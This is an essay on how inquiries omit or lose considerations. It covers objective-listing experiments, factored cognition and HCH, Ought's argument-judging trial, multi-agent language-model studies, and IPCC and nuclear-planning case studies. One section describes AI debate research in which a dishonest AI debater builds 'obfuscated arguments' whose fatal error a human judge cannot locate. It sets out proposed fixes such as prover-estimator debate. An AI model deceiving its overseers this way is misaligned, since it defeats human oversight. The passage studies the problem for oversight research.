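*Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) reports three experiments that tested how well business students could list what they themselves wanted. This might be easier than listing causes of engine trouble, because it doesn't depend on knowing about cars. The students first wrote down every objective that mattered to them in a decision. They then went through a master list of about 30 possible objectives, ticked those that mattered, and marked which of these they had already written down.

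The first experiment was about choosing a business school, which all the students had already done in real life. They ticked 13.6 objectives on average but had thought of only 6.0 of them unaided. Seventy-one per cent of the students had left out at least one of the five objectives they ranked highest, and 10 per cent had left out the most important one. The students might have ranked their own ideas higher out of pride, so in the second experiment another group waited a week before ranking. In that group, 35 per cent had missed their most important objective.

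The third experiment comes close to testing Benjamin Franklin's advice to collect reasons over several days. Students looking for a summer internship had a week to think about their objectives, with a reminder halfway through and encouragement to consult other people. They still came up with fewer than half of the objectives they later ticked, 6.8 out of 14.8. On a nine-point scale of importance, they gave an average of 7.4 to the objectives they had thought of and 6.8 to those they had missed.

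Keeney had found much the same in business. In 1995 he began helping Seagate, then the world's largest maker of disc drives, set objectives for a new software company. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompted them with topics they had neglected, and sent them their lists to correct. The combined list had 39 specific objectives, and the managers agreed that it represented what the company wanted. The average executive had named 14 of them, or 36 per cent.

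Three of the 39 objectives came from one executive each, so a random panel of six of the 12 executives would have had only an even chance of naming any given one of them. One of the three, being a good corporate citizen, was the only objective that concerned society at large. Keeney's prompts had covered society, but 11 of the 12 executives offered nothing under that heading. An inquiry into the long-term future needs to be less likely to overlook people who aren't on the panel.

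Bond and colleagues point out that they have no direct evidence that incomplete lists lead to worse decisions. An option that is best on the objectives someone remembers may well be best on the others too. People may also tick master-list items that matter little to them, although they rated these items highly a few days later. But students were generous when they matched their own items to the master list, so their lists were probably less complete than the figures suggest. One student claimed credit for "interact with senior managers" after writing something about multicultural co-workers.

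### Which prompts help

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, looked for causes and remedies. They first asked students why they had missed so many objectives, just after the students had seen how many. About half said they had thought too narrowly, dwelling on a few aspects of the decision, and about a third said they hadn't thought hard enough. The earlier data supported both explanations. In the first experiment on choosing a business school, for example, Bond and colleagues sorted the objectives into four categories. Students averaged 2.6 objectives in their best category, where an even spread would have given 1.8, and 0.6 in their worst, where it would have given 1.4.

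Giving people examples did not widen their thinking. Students choosing a business school who started with four sample objectives later recognised, on a master list, an average of 10.8 objectives they had missed, compared with 7.9 for students who started with none. Three of the four examples concerned reputation or ranking, so a more varied set might have done less harm. Category headings such as "personal costs" led students to write down more objectives, but they missed as many from the master list as students without headings.

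People listed more of their objectives on a second attempt, mainly when they were told that their first list was probably incomplete. In the largest experiment, 295 students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for an internship and then received one of six prompts. Students who were simply asked to review the list and add anything missing added 0.55 objectives on average. Others read that people typically list less than half of their significant objectives at first, and that the missing ones are just as important. They added 2.77. When the same message ended with a request for at least three, six or nine more, students added 3.08, 3.90 and 4.87 respectively. Students rated the objectives they added as highly as their original ones.

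Bond and colleagues therefore advise people to write a first list alone, try to double it, use categories to extend it, and consult a master list only at the end. Members of a group should do this separately before they talk, because hearing other people's ideas can draw them away from their own. None of the prompts led students to a complete list, and they still found many more relevant objectives when they saw the master list.

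### Experts with checklists

A defender of decomposed inquiry can object that experts with a checklist, not unaided students, would list the considerations for a serious question.

Knowing the subject helps. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* describes an experiment with pruned trees in which people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, though they too gave "other" too little weight. Fox and Clemen likewise found that the pull towards equal shares weakens as people know more about the subject. But they also found this pull among leading experts in decision analysis, whom an organisation might hire to structure a difficult question, so expertise in the method evidently doesn't make up for a lack of knowledge about the subject.

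The mechanics improved less than one would hope, even though a mechanic sees many cars that won't start, finds out what was wrong with each, and learns within hours whether the repair worked. Experts who have to go beyond their data can do much worse. Slovic and colleagues report a study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the seven ranges contained it.

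Checklists worked well in these studies when they were nearly complete. The master lists roughly doubled the number of objectives people took into account. But the pruned fault tree was also a checklist, and people who used it paid little attention to what it lacked. A checklist helps people with the considerations its compilers knew about, but may make them less likely to look for others.

### Lists without an answer key

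In all these experiments, the researchers could measure omissions because they knew which branches they had cut from the tree and had a master list of objectives. Nobody has a complete list of considerations for the far future. If a panel names 12 considerations about nanotechnology, nobody can look up whether there are 15 in all or 150, and estimating how many are missing is also difficult.

Bond and colleagues' first master list was incomplete, even for an everyday decision. They wrote its 28 entries with the help of former business students, but a few participants had objectives that weren't on it. The researchers added three that more than one person had written in, including the school's ranking, an obvious reason for choosing a business school.

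The experiments probably also understate the difficulty of long-term questions, because the students already had their objectives and only had to recall them. Someone thinking about the next thousand years has to work out considerations she may never have met. Most of the events that matter in Bostrom's nanotechnology ladder, for example, have never occurred, and memory can be a poor guide to such events. Slovic and colleagues quote the geographer Robert Kates, who found in 1962 that people on flood plains tended to treat the floods they had recently experienced as the worst that could happen. He blamed an inability "to conceptualize floods that have never occurred".

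Relevant considerations are also harder to recognize when the question is about the long term. A student who reads "school ranking" knows at once whether she cares about it, but someone who reads "public reaction to a massive research project" on a list of considerations about nanotechnology may not see why it belongs there until she has thought about when people will start to prepare for the dangers. A master list for such questions would need an explanation of how each entry could change the answer.

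On the other hand, thinking of one consideration can lead an analyst to another. If she had an independent even chance of thinking of each of the seven steps on Bostrom's ladder, she would find all seven only about once in 128 attempts. But several of the steps are replies to the one before. An analyst who has thought of "irresponsible people will build it anyway", for example, is already close to asking how far ahead the responsible ones are. Her real chances are presumably better, at least for those steps. The step about machine superintelligence comes from another field, and someone thinking narrowly is most likely to miss a consideration of that kind.

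The most effective prompt in the 2010 experiments doesn't require a list of correct answers, so any panel can tell its members that first lists usually leave out about half of what matters and ask them to double theirs. The panel can also reuse the questions behind earlier reversals, such as whether somebody else will act anyway, what might arrive first, and how other people will respond. Asking these questions would probably have revealed several rungs of the nanotechnology ladder, but it could still miss a new kind of reversal. The panel also can't tell when to stop, since students told to find nine more objectives found more than those told to find six, and rated them just as important.

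## Answering subquestions without seeing the whole

Once an inquiry has a list of considerations, somebody has to study each one, usually without knowing much about the others. Factored cognition is an extreme form of decomposed inquiry in which each worker sees only a small piece of the problem and works on it briefly. Rafael Harth's essay series *Factored Cognition* describes the process as recursive, meaning that workers can split their pieces again in the same way.

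1. A worker receives a question and a short time to answer it, such as an hour.
2. If she can answer it in that time, she does.
3. If she can't, she writes subquestions that would help. Each goes to another worker, who knows only what the subquestion tells him and follows the same steps.
4. She reads the replies, asks more subquestions if she has time, and writes an answer.
5. The answer goes to whoever asked her.

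If every worker asks ten subquestions, a tree with ten levels contains about 1.1 billion workers. If each works for one day, they do about three million years of work in total, but none of them thinks about anything for longer than a day.

Researchers devised the method for AI. It is much easier to collect examples of what a sensible person does in ten minutes than in ten years, so a developer could train a model to imitate how people do short tasks, then have many copies work on one hard question. This helps only if the short tasks can be combined into a good answer, and researchers can test that with people too.

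### Humans consulting HCH

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described an idealised version called HCH, which stands for "humans consulting HCH". In it, a man named Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. In 2016 Christiano called this the best way he knew to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, though he admitted it had plenty of problems.

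In *implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano argues that the answer to a complicated question depends on the answers to many others. How long a flight will take, for example, depends on the weather, the crew and the congestion at the destination, and the crew's competence depends on each of its members. Ideally, we would learn the right answer to every related question first. He therefore defines a person's considered judgement about a question as the answer she would give after a few days' work, if during those days she could look up her own considered judgement about anything else.

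This sounds circular, but it can be written as an equation. Let J be a function that gives an answer to any question, and let R[Q, J] be the answer the person reaches on question Q after a few days with J to consult. J is her considered judgement if, for every Q,

J(Q) = R[Q, J]

In other words, a few more days of thought with J's help would not change any of J's answers.

Chess shows why this could be powerful. To find out whether White can win from a position, Hugh lists White's moves and asks whether White wins from the position each one leads to. His copies do the same until they reach positions where the game is over. Hugh would then play perfectly, although each copy needs to know little more than the rules. Christiano accepts that most questions don't divide so neatly, but he expects that being able to examine every intermediate question will still help a great deal, partly because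 Hugh can also ask which method to use and what he may have overlooked.

That last question is HCH's main protection against omissions, but the copy who receives it has the same knowledge and habits as Hugh and so may miss the same things. In Bond and colleagues' experiments, people who tried a second time added objectives to their lists but still missed many that they recognised later.

Christiano himself raises a related doubt with the example of a four-year-old, whose considered judgement about political economy would be no better than her first reaction because she wouldn't know what to ask. He thinks there is a good chance that adults have passed a threshold, since they know to ask how to approach a question and can use the answer. If no such threshold exists, adults thinking about the next thousand years may be in the same position as the child.

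The equation can also have more than one solution. Suppose that whether we should start a nanotechnology project depends on whether our rivals will start one, and whether they will depends on what we do. If Hugh's copies refer these two questions back and forth, "both start" and "neither starts" may each be consistent, and the definition doesn't select the better one. Christiano's extreme example is an answer that makes anyone who reads it repeat it in response to every other question. He thought this unlikely and hoped that careful checking would prevent it. If it didn't, he would want people to concentrate on questions that never lead back to themselves. That would be a serious restriction for long-term policy, where what we should do often depends on how others will respond.

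### A question about nuclear waste

To see how a tree can go wrong when everyone in it does good work, suppose a government must decide whether to seal its spent nuclear fuel in a deep repository now or keep it in guarded stores on the surface for another century. Ana receives the question and asks three others:

- **Repository:** How likely is a serious leak in the next 10,000 years?
- **Surface stores:** How likely is a serious release in the next hundred years?
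- **Waiting:** What might we gain by putting off the decision?

The worker on the repository asks how fast groundwater would corrode the canisters and how fast any leak would spread through the rock. The worker on the surface stores asks how often states have lost control of guarded sites within a century and how much a release would harm people nearby. The worker on waiting asks whether better disposal methods are likely and whether future reactors could run on the spent fuel.

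The six replies come back. Corrosion is slow and the rock is sound, so the first worker puts the chance of a leak at one in 1,000. The second puts the chance of a release from the surface stores at one in 50. The third learns that better disposal is unlikely but that future reactors could well use the fuel, which would make it valuable. He allows for the uncertainty and reports that waiting has a modest benefit. Ana recommends sealing the repository. (All these findings are invented.)

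But if the fuel is valuable, it is also worth digging up, and people might tunnel into the repository long after everyone has forgotten what is in it. The chance of a leak would then depend more on digging than on corrosion. The worker who learnt that the fuel could be valuable was thinking about the benefits of delay, and the one who estimated leaks had no reason to ask about reactors. Ana might have made the connection, but the fact reached her only as part of a "modest benefit", so nobody noticed that the fuel's value affected the risk of a leak.

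Ana could send out another question, asking whether anything found under one heading matters to another. Whoever answers it will need the six original findings, because the summaries have already left out the important one. One person can check all 15 pairs of findings in an hour, but a tree with a billion workers produces far too many pairs to check. Some versions of HCH let workers pass on a pointer to an earlier worker's full notes, which keeps the fact about reactors available, though someone still has to think of looking for it.

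### Judging an argument one step at a time

In 2020 Ought, a research organisation that studied factored cognition, reported a trial of whether people could evaluate an argument they saw only in pieces. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that they thought was at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. In both cases, the expert then argued for the claim, supporting it with subclaims and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against the argument.

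The judges had not read the review, and each judgement covered a single step. For one step, a judge saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the claim was if they were all true. For another, a judge saw one subclaim with the quotations for and against it. At least four people judged each step.

Ought analysed 49 of these argument trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. It collected 2,722 judgements on these trees and two simpler versions of each. It combined the judgements by a weakest-link rule, accepting a claim only if every step in its tree seemed valid. To apply this rule, Ought had to choose how to merge several people's estimates of the same step and how high a merged estimate to require.

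With the settings that worked best in hindsight, the judges accepted 11 claims from the full trees, of which 10 were true (a precision of 0.91). But they accepted only 10 of the 24 true claims (a recall of 0.42), and they classified 69 per cent of the claims correctly. People who saw a claim with no evidence did no better than chance, so the separate steps did contain useful information.

Accuracy depended heavily on the settings. Under the best ones, a step failed if roughly the lowest estimate was below 23 per cent, which almost gave the most sceptical judge a veto. When Ought used the 25th percentile of the estimates and a threshold of 50 per cent, accuracy fell to 0.59. With the median and a threshold of 75 per cent, it fell to 0.55. Rejecting every claim unread would have scored 0.51, and even people who had seen no evidence could score 0.55 if Ought chose the best settings for them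 afterwards. The trial gives some reason to think that people can catch bad arguments in this way, but the figure of 0.91 is little evidence of how well they would do on new ones.

The weakest-link rule also becomes harder to satisfy as arguments get longer. Ought's full trees had 4.2 steps on average. If judges wrongly reject 5 per cent of sound steps, independently of one another, a sound argument with four steps passes 81 per cent of the time and one with 50 steps passes 8 per cent. A lower threshold would let through more long, sound arguments but also more false steps.

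### Missing evidence and scattered context

Ought then looked at individual mistakes, using the settings that gave an accuracy of 0.59. The judges had accepted nine false claims. In eight of these cases, they had failed to notice that key evidence was missing.

One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's *political statement* had spread around the world despite a ban in China. According to the subclaims, the reviewer emphasised the film's political statements and its criticism of Chinese communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. A quick reader could miss that none of the subclaims is that the reviewer was glad about the political statement itself. The reviewer was in fact glad about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert had read the review and could have explained this in a sentence, but the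 rules allowed only quotations, and there was no passage to quote.

Ought proposed letting the second expert object in their own words. This would probably help, because that expert knew the whole text, but in a full tree of short tasks nobody knows the whole text. A worker who receives four findings and the question "Is this policy wise?" is in much the same position as the students with the pruned fault tree, who paid too little attention to the branches that had been removed.

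A second kind of mistake came from context spread across the review. One claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations described "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", which sound like teenagers. The reviewer was being rude about people in their twenties. Various remarks elsewhere made this clear, including a mention that one of them had graduated from college, but no short quotation did so. Ought expressed the general problem with probabilities. If S is the claim, q the quotation and t the full text, then

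P(S | q) > 0.6 but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

The judge's estimate could be reasonable given q and still be badly wrong. More careful judges wouldn't help, because they would still receive a quotation of about 200 characters in place of a review that might have 5,000.

The same problem made judges reject true claims. For six of the 12 true claims they rejected, the evidence was too ambiguous or indirect to fit into a small tree. In one review, a paragraph by Ebert describes a decent woman in the film who suffers one petty indignity after another. No sentence in it praises the film, but the paragraph as a whole gives the impression that he liked it.

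The trial was easier than a long-term inquiry in that people who had read everything divided up the argument, but harder than HCH in that the judges couldn't ask follow-up questions. Ought expected larger trees to deal better with indirect evidence, but its results didn't show whether even two layers were better than one.

### Ten minutes each

An earlier experiment had people do the work themselves instead of judging someone else's. In autumn 2018, Ben Goldhaber had programmers solve mathematical problems in relay. Each player worked on a problem for ten minutes, then passed a shared document and the code written so far to someone who had never seen either. The problems came from Project Euler, a website whose puzzles need both mathematical insight and a working program. A typical problem is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers.

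The 103 players started 40 problems and solved four. The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because of one wrong line of code that none of them found. For some problems, players received ten pages of notes and spent all their time reading them. One participant remembered making the most progress when a predecessor had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which she could do without understanding the rest.

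These figures are weaker evidence against factoring than they seem. The players spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, while one person working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes. Many of the problems therefore received little more time than a single solver would have used. The players were also new to the game, and nobody ran a proper comparison. The relay differs from HCH because everyone received the original problem and worked in a line, with no branches. But in both a relay and a tree, each time work changes hands, somebody has to write down what matters and somebody else has to spend part of a short turn understanding it.

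### Conflicting interests or bad communication

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, thought the relay's failure was predictable from ordinary working life. In a deliberately one-sided essay, he gave the example of a business owner and a lawyer drafting a contract. The owner knows what she wants and the lawyer knows the law. People have had commercial reasons for centuries to learn how to combine these kinds of knowledge, but he would still expect a better contract from an owner who knew the law herself.

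An engineer who joined the discussion gave one reason such knowledge is hard to divide. On his projects, the best solution to a laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm, and the best solution to a chip problem was sometimes to realise that the customer needed something else. Ten people could design a better product than one, but only by explaining things to each other until their understanding overlapped heavily, and a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would have failed.

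Others objected that large companies achieve things individuals can't. Wentworth agreed, and accepted that production lines and competitive markets divide some problems well. But his claim was about whether a group can succeed when *no member* does a large part of the thinking. He added that a general method has to divide nearly every subproblem it meets, and failing to divide a single important one can spoil the result.

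He also argued that persuasive messages would be more likely than others to reach the top of a tree. A worker near the bottom might ignore her subquestion and write that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If this sounded compelling, her superior would pass it on, and so would the next, without anyone needing to be dishonest. If, for illustration, an ordinary finding has a one in ten chance of surviving each summary, its chance of reaching the top over six levels is one in a million. A message alarming enough to survive each summary nine times in ten has a 53 per cent chance.

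This is a problem for anyone looking for crucial considerations, because a real one may also first appear as a worker's remark that the whole inquiry is asking the wrong question. If superiors learn to discard such remarks, they will discard the true ones too. A crucial consideration that seems dull, like the reactor fuel in Ana's inquiry, is no more likely to get through than an ordinary finding.

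Wei Dai, another participant, questioned whether human organisations are good evidence about HCH. Economists attribute most of the inefficiency of firms and markets to people having different interests. HCH consists of copies of one person, who have no reason to hide information or take credit from each other, and in theory it has unlimited free labour. Dai was sceptical of HCH on other grounds, but he asked why shared interests and free labour wouldn't be enough to avoid the problems of real organisations.

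Wentworth replied that he had worked in start-ups of about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Someone else described a shared house whose residents trusted each other completely but spent hours each week during the Covid-19 pandemic negotiating rules about takeaways and walks. Eventually they agreed that each person would estimate the infection risk of whatever they did and pay the house a dollar per unit of risk. The arguments largely stopped, because everyone could see from the price how much a risk mattered to the others. Dai granted that working out such prices takes effort, but thought that an endless supply of workers could manage it.

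Anecdotes about start-ups and shared houses can't easily settle this, but Ana's inquiry suggests that Dai's two conditions are not sufficient. Her workers all wanted the right answer, and more workers would not have helped unless one of them had looked at reactors and leaks together. Ought's judges had no departments to protect either, and they overlooked missing evidence, though some of the arguments they saw were deliberately made to support a falsehood. Dai's point does weaken the more general inference from human bureaucracies, because we can't tell from their record how much would go wrong among people with no conflicts of interest.

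### Whether ordinary thought already works this way

Harth conjectures that understanding itself works by factoring, which would mean that factored cognition need not fail on questions that take real understanding. Most people can't work out 12 × 17 in one step, so they think of 10 × 17, then 2 × 17, then the sum. Someone choosing a present for a friend soon asks what the friend's hobbies are, or what she has complained about lately. Harth thinks that anyone who works on a problem for a while will find themselves producing smaller problems.

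If he is right, a tree of short tasks and a person who thinks for a hundred years both use subquestions. Harth nevertheless concluded that the tree would do much worse, for two reasons.

The first is that good questions depend on earlier answers. A chess player may study several lines before she sees that the bishop is the real danger, and only then can she ask how to deal with it. Harth models this by supposing that each answer adds a fixed fraction *c* to what the thinker already understands. Starting from 1, her understanding after *t* answers is

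f(t) = (1 + c)ᵗ

A worker with an hour might get excellent answers to ten subquestions, each improving her result by 50 per cent. Starting from 1 and compounding, she reaches about 58. Someone who thinks for years gets poorer answers, each adding only 1 per cent, but has time for 1,000 of them and reaches about 21,000. I chose these numbers for illustration, and the exponent, which is the number of answers, matters more than the exact figures. The worker could ask a copy of herself which questions to ask, but Harth doubts this would help much, because finding the right questions may be about as hard as solving the problem.

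The second reason is that workers can share only what they write down. A worker can't acquire in an hour, or from a report, the kind of intuition that comes from seeing thousands of examples. Workers also misjudge which of their findings matter to everyone else. Harth believed that one of the main concepts in his own essays began as a footnote. If he had been answering only one subquestion, he might have left it in the footnote.

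Harth's model leaves out a lot, as he says, and real progress comes in jumps. But it shows what a long-term inquiry would have to test. If experts usually know the right subquestions at the start, short tasks may be enough. In the nanotechnology ladder, several considerations emerged only in response to earlier ones, which suggests that someone needs to work on the question for longer.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

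The problems discussed so far arise when considerations don't reach the person who decides. An inquiry can also accept a bad argument even when every participant has strong reason to think it is bad.

Researchers found the problem while studying debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judges them. In one form, a debater supports its answer with several subclaims, and its opponent picks one to dispute. The first debater then splits that subclaim into smaller ones, and the process repeats until the disputed claim is small enough for the judge to check. The judge doesn't have to read the whole argument, but the method works only if an honest opponent can tell where the mistake is.

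Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), tried the method with human debaters and judges. They fixed several faults in the rules, but a dishonest debater could still often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, and they found no way to prevent this. They called this an obfuscated argument and thought the problem might seriously limit both debate and attempts to build AI from trees of short tasks.

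For example, suppose N is the product of two large primes. Fast tests can show that N isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater claims that N is prime because it has no factor between 2 and its square root. The debater divides this range into 1,000 shorter ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these subclaims is false, though the dishonest debater doesn't need to know which. The honest opponent knows that one is false but can only guess which, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right.

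The judge can't check everything. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation may be short in a form an AI can judge but too long for even the AI to write out in a form a human can judge. The debate can therefore follow only a few paths through the argument.

Something similar could happen in a long-term inquiry. Somebody presents a 50-step case for starting a nanotechnology project, and each step seems plausible to the specialist who checks it. A historian points out that arguments of this kind have usually led to the wrong decision. That is evidence against the conclusion, but it isn't an objection to any particular step, so it wouldn't count under the weakest-link rule.

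In 2025 a group that included Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, proposed prover-estimator debate as a way round the problem. One system, the prover, splits the claim as before. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability instead of having to find the false one. The prover must then pick a subclaim whose probability it disputes. In the example, the estimator can give each range a 0.1 per cent chance of containing a factor. Over 1,000 ranges this adds up to one expected factor, which is consistent with N not being prime. The prover can't show that any of these estimates is wrong, because it can't locate the factor.

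The protocol is meant to let an honest system win without doing much more computation than its opponent. However, the proof assumes that honest arguments are stable, meaning roughly that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't change the conclusion. A sound argument might need all of its 1,000 steps. If the estimator gives each step a 99.9 per cent chance of being right and treats them as independent, the conclusion has only a 37 per cent chance of being right. The honest system would have to show that some step deserved 100 per cent instead of 99.9. It would do better with an argument that rests on several separate lines of evidence, so that a small error in one makes little difference.

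Many important questions may have stable arguments, but the proof doesn't show that they do. Long-term questions are worrying because a small change in one probability can reverse the verdict when large benefits and large harms nearly cancel. In the nanotechnology ladder, the verdict reverses at every rung. An honest inquirer might know the right answer to such a question but have no stable argument for it.

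### Language models with scattered facts

Researchers can use language models to run these experiments many times. In 2019 a system based on GPT-2 split questions, such as which of Ernest Rutherford's schools was founded last, into parts, looked up the answer to each part and combined the results. It answered about 30 per cent of the questions correctly. More recent studies test whether a group of models can pool facts when each model has only some of them.

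*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) uses hidden profiles, a type of task from research on human groups. The facts everyone has point to a wrong answer, and the right one emerges only when members share the facts they hold alone. In one task, four agents must choose where to evacuate people. They all know that two towns have good shelter and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to a third place, North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to the first town, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to the second town, and the fourth that a fire has stopped the truck. Together, the facts about the river and the dam rule out the bridge, and those about the truck and the fire rule out the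 tunnel. In Bostrom's terms, each agent holds one component of a crucial consideration.

Across 65 tasks and 15 models, single agents with all the facts were right 80.7 per cent of the time, compared with 30.1 per cent for groups with the facts split among their members, even after discussion.

To find out why, Li and colleagues ran 18 of the tasks under different rules. Groups of GPT-4.1 agents that talked freely were right 3.7 per cent of the time. When every agent had to reveal all its facts in the first round, the figure rose to 92.6 per cent. When an extra agent summarised the discussion after each round, it rose only to 24.1 per cent. So the agents could combine the facts well once they had them, but a summary helped little when nobody had mentioned the facts that mattered. In Ana's inquiry the summary itself caused the problem, so a real organisation would need to check both what people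 shared and how it was summarised.

A much less demanding rule did nearly as well as full disclosure. For two rounds, each agent gave one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading answer might be wrong, and then everyone weighed the evidence and voted. Groups of GPT-4.1 agents reached 80 per cent accuracy this way. Discussion seemed to help larger groups less. It improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven, though most group sizes were tested on only five to seven tasks.

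AI companies have since released much stronger models, but these still do poorly when they only take turns to speak. In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) report that DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 95.4 per cent of the same benchmark correctly when given all the facts, but 43.1 per cent after a discussion in fixed order. They then added a controller that decides who speaks next and what to ask. It doesn't see the agents' private facts, but it tracks how confident the agents are, how much they disagree and whether the last message contained anything new. It can then ask an agent to challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement or supply a new fact, or turn to whoever has said least.

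With a controller that followed simple fixed rules, DeepSeek V4 Pro got every task right. Across 12 models, accuracy averaged 83 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for discussion in fixed order. Removing the option of turning to the quietest agent did the most harm. This comparison may overstate the method's advantage. The controller can test how several possible messages change the agents' beliefs before choosing one, which takes a lot of extra work. Its scores also appear to be out of 45 tasks, although the benchmark has 65, so the two sets of figures may not cover the same questions.

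Babu and colleagues also found that models can do worse when given all the facts than when the facts are split among them and they have to discuss. On a second set of tasks, about planning group travel, models with all the facts and no discussion averaged 37 per cent. Models that each had only some of the facts averaged 50 per cent after a discussion in fixed order and 65 per cent with the rule-based controller. Perhaps facts are easier to weigh when they arrive one at a time with an explanation. But a language model generated these tasks, and the low score with complete information could also mean that some of them are badly made.

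All these tests concern whether a group loses facts that its members already hold. Each relevant fact is held by someone in the group, the possible answers are listed, and there are few enough facts for everyone to share all of theirs. Li and colleagues also kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 could usually solve it with all the facts, which excludes questions too large for one model to answer. In an inquiry with thousands of findings, people can't share everything, so they have to ask the right person for the right fact. Relevance may also be harder to recognise than in the evacuation task, where even the quietest agent can see that a flooding dam affects the choice of route. The worker who learnt that reactors could use spent fuel would have had to see that this was relevant to leaks.

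## How large expert inquiries have missed or lost important considerations

In the evacuation task, groups usually failed because nobody mentioned the facts that mattered. A large expert inquiry can fail even after somebody has mentioned them, sometimes in print. Three well-documented cases concern the West Antarctic ice sheet, the fires that nuclear weapons start, and the risk of a reactor accident.

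### An ice sheet left out of a table

Governments rely on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) for regular assessments of climate research. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II covers the effects on people and nature, and separate teams write the chapters. The West Antarctic ice sheet matters to both groups. In the fourth assessment (IPCC, 2007), Working Group II estimated that losing nearly all of the ice sheet would eventually raise sea level by about 5 metres.

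The glacier researcher John Mercer had warned of this danger in a 1978 *Nature* article, quoted by the blog Climate Code Red (2017). He argued that warming beyond a critical level would destroy the floating ice shelves and that the ice resting on ground below sea level would follow. He also argued that most of the sheet could disappear within a century, and thought this might be under way within about 50 years.

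In their third assessment (2001), IPCC authors judged the West Antarctic ice sheet stable until 2100 and gave a very uncertain upper limit for how fast it could lose ice after that. In 2007 they gave no estimate for either period. *The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) examines why, using interviews and IPCC documents. The climate scientist Judith Curry reprinted long extracts with her own comments in *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012).

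Working Group I left the danger of faster ice loss out of its sea-level estimates mainly because of new evidence that this danger might be closer than people had thought. Parts of the ice sheet were already losing ice quickly, which cast doubt on the existing models. The group assumed that ice would keep flowing into the sea at the recently observed rate, and labelled the figures in its sea-level table a "model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". The text warned that the rise could be larger, but many readers paid more attention to the numbers.

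Leaving a possible change out of a sum has the same effect on the total as estimating it at zero. Suppose the published range is 20 to 60 centimetres and a city builds its sea wall for 60. If rapid ice flow has a one in ten chance of adding another 50 centimetres, there is a one in ten chance that the wall will be too low, even if the published range is otherwise correct. (These figures are invented.)

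O'Reilly and colleagues concluded that new writing teams and a new report structure had accentuated the uncertainty. The evidence was also scattered across chapters. The IPCC's chapter on projections referred readers to another chapter for evidence that the sea stood 4 to 6 metres higher in the last warm period between ice ages. Melting in Greenland may not explain all of that, which suggests that Antarctica contributed, but a table of model results could not include this kind of evidence.

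Experts could have given a range despite their disagreement. The same IPCC assessment gave the full spread of plausible values for climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles. Working Group II also gave a range for the ice sheets' long-term contribution to sea-level rise and stated its confidence in that range. Dividing the work helped here, because Working Group II could give an estimate even though another group had decided not to.

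The case counts as a loss because the authors knew about the danger, but it did not appear in the table that most readers used. The label stated this omission, but it still bothered Antarctic specialists when they met in 2009. O'Reilly and colleagues accept that the authors may have been right not to force a consensus. Curry thought the 2001 authors had been overconfident, and that the 2007 authors should have explained what had changed and included every plausible scenario, even if the estimates were rough.

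The climate scientist James Hansen suspected that experts were also holding back. Hansen (2007) recalls a lawyer asking him to name a glaciologist who publicly agreed that the sea would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions continued as usual. He couldn't immediately think of one, although he had sensed deep concern in conversations and emails. An assessment based on published work can't easily include a worry that experts share only in private.

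A later IPCC report included an extreme projection of Antarctic ice loss, which other researchers now dispute. SciTechDaily's *Rethinking the “Doomsday Glacier”* (2024) describes a Dartmouth College study that found a rapid collapse of the Thwaites Glacier this century highly unlikely, although all the study's projections still showed the ice retreating rapidly. Morlighem, one of the researchers, pointed out that planners often look at the highest estimates when they consider building sea walls or moving people. Including the danger corrected the earlier omission, but planners still had to decide how much weight to give it.

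### Fire left out of war plans

American nuclear war planners decide how many weapons to use by predicting what each will destroy. For more than half a century they counted damage from blast (the wave of high pressure) but left out damage from fire. Lynn Eden set out to explain why in *Whole World on Fire* (2004). The planners had plenty of examples of what fire could do. Hughes points out in *Comments on Lynn Eden's Whole World on Fire* that it had devastated Hamburg, Dresden, Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki during the Second World War.

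A 2005 Atomic Archive review of Eden's *Whole World on Fire* describes the book's example of a 300-kiloton weapon exploding over the Pentagon. The resulting fire would cover about 45 to 60 square miles.

Eden traces the neglect to the US Air Force's doctrine of precision bombing. The Air Force built up the knowledge it needed to destroy particular targets and became very good at predicting blast, but learnt much less about predicting fire. Experts outside the military reinforced this imbalance. In her view, even a well-funded and highly professional organisation can end up with a poor picture of the world if it concentrates on what it does well and leaves out the rest. Such a gap can also sustain itself, because planners without a formula for fire can't include it in their calculations, and if they never ask for a formula, nobody has much reason to develop one.

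Bakich writes in a review of *Whole World on Fire* that counting only blast damage led the government to buy far more weapons than it "needed" and to underestimate what a nuclear war would do. Suppose one weapon destroys 20 square miles by blast and 50 by fire. A planner who must destroy 100 square miles and counts only blast will ask for five weapons when two might be enough. The planner will also report that the five destroy 100 square miles, although their fires could destroy far more.

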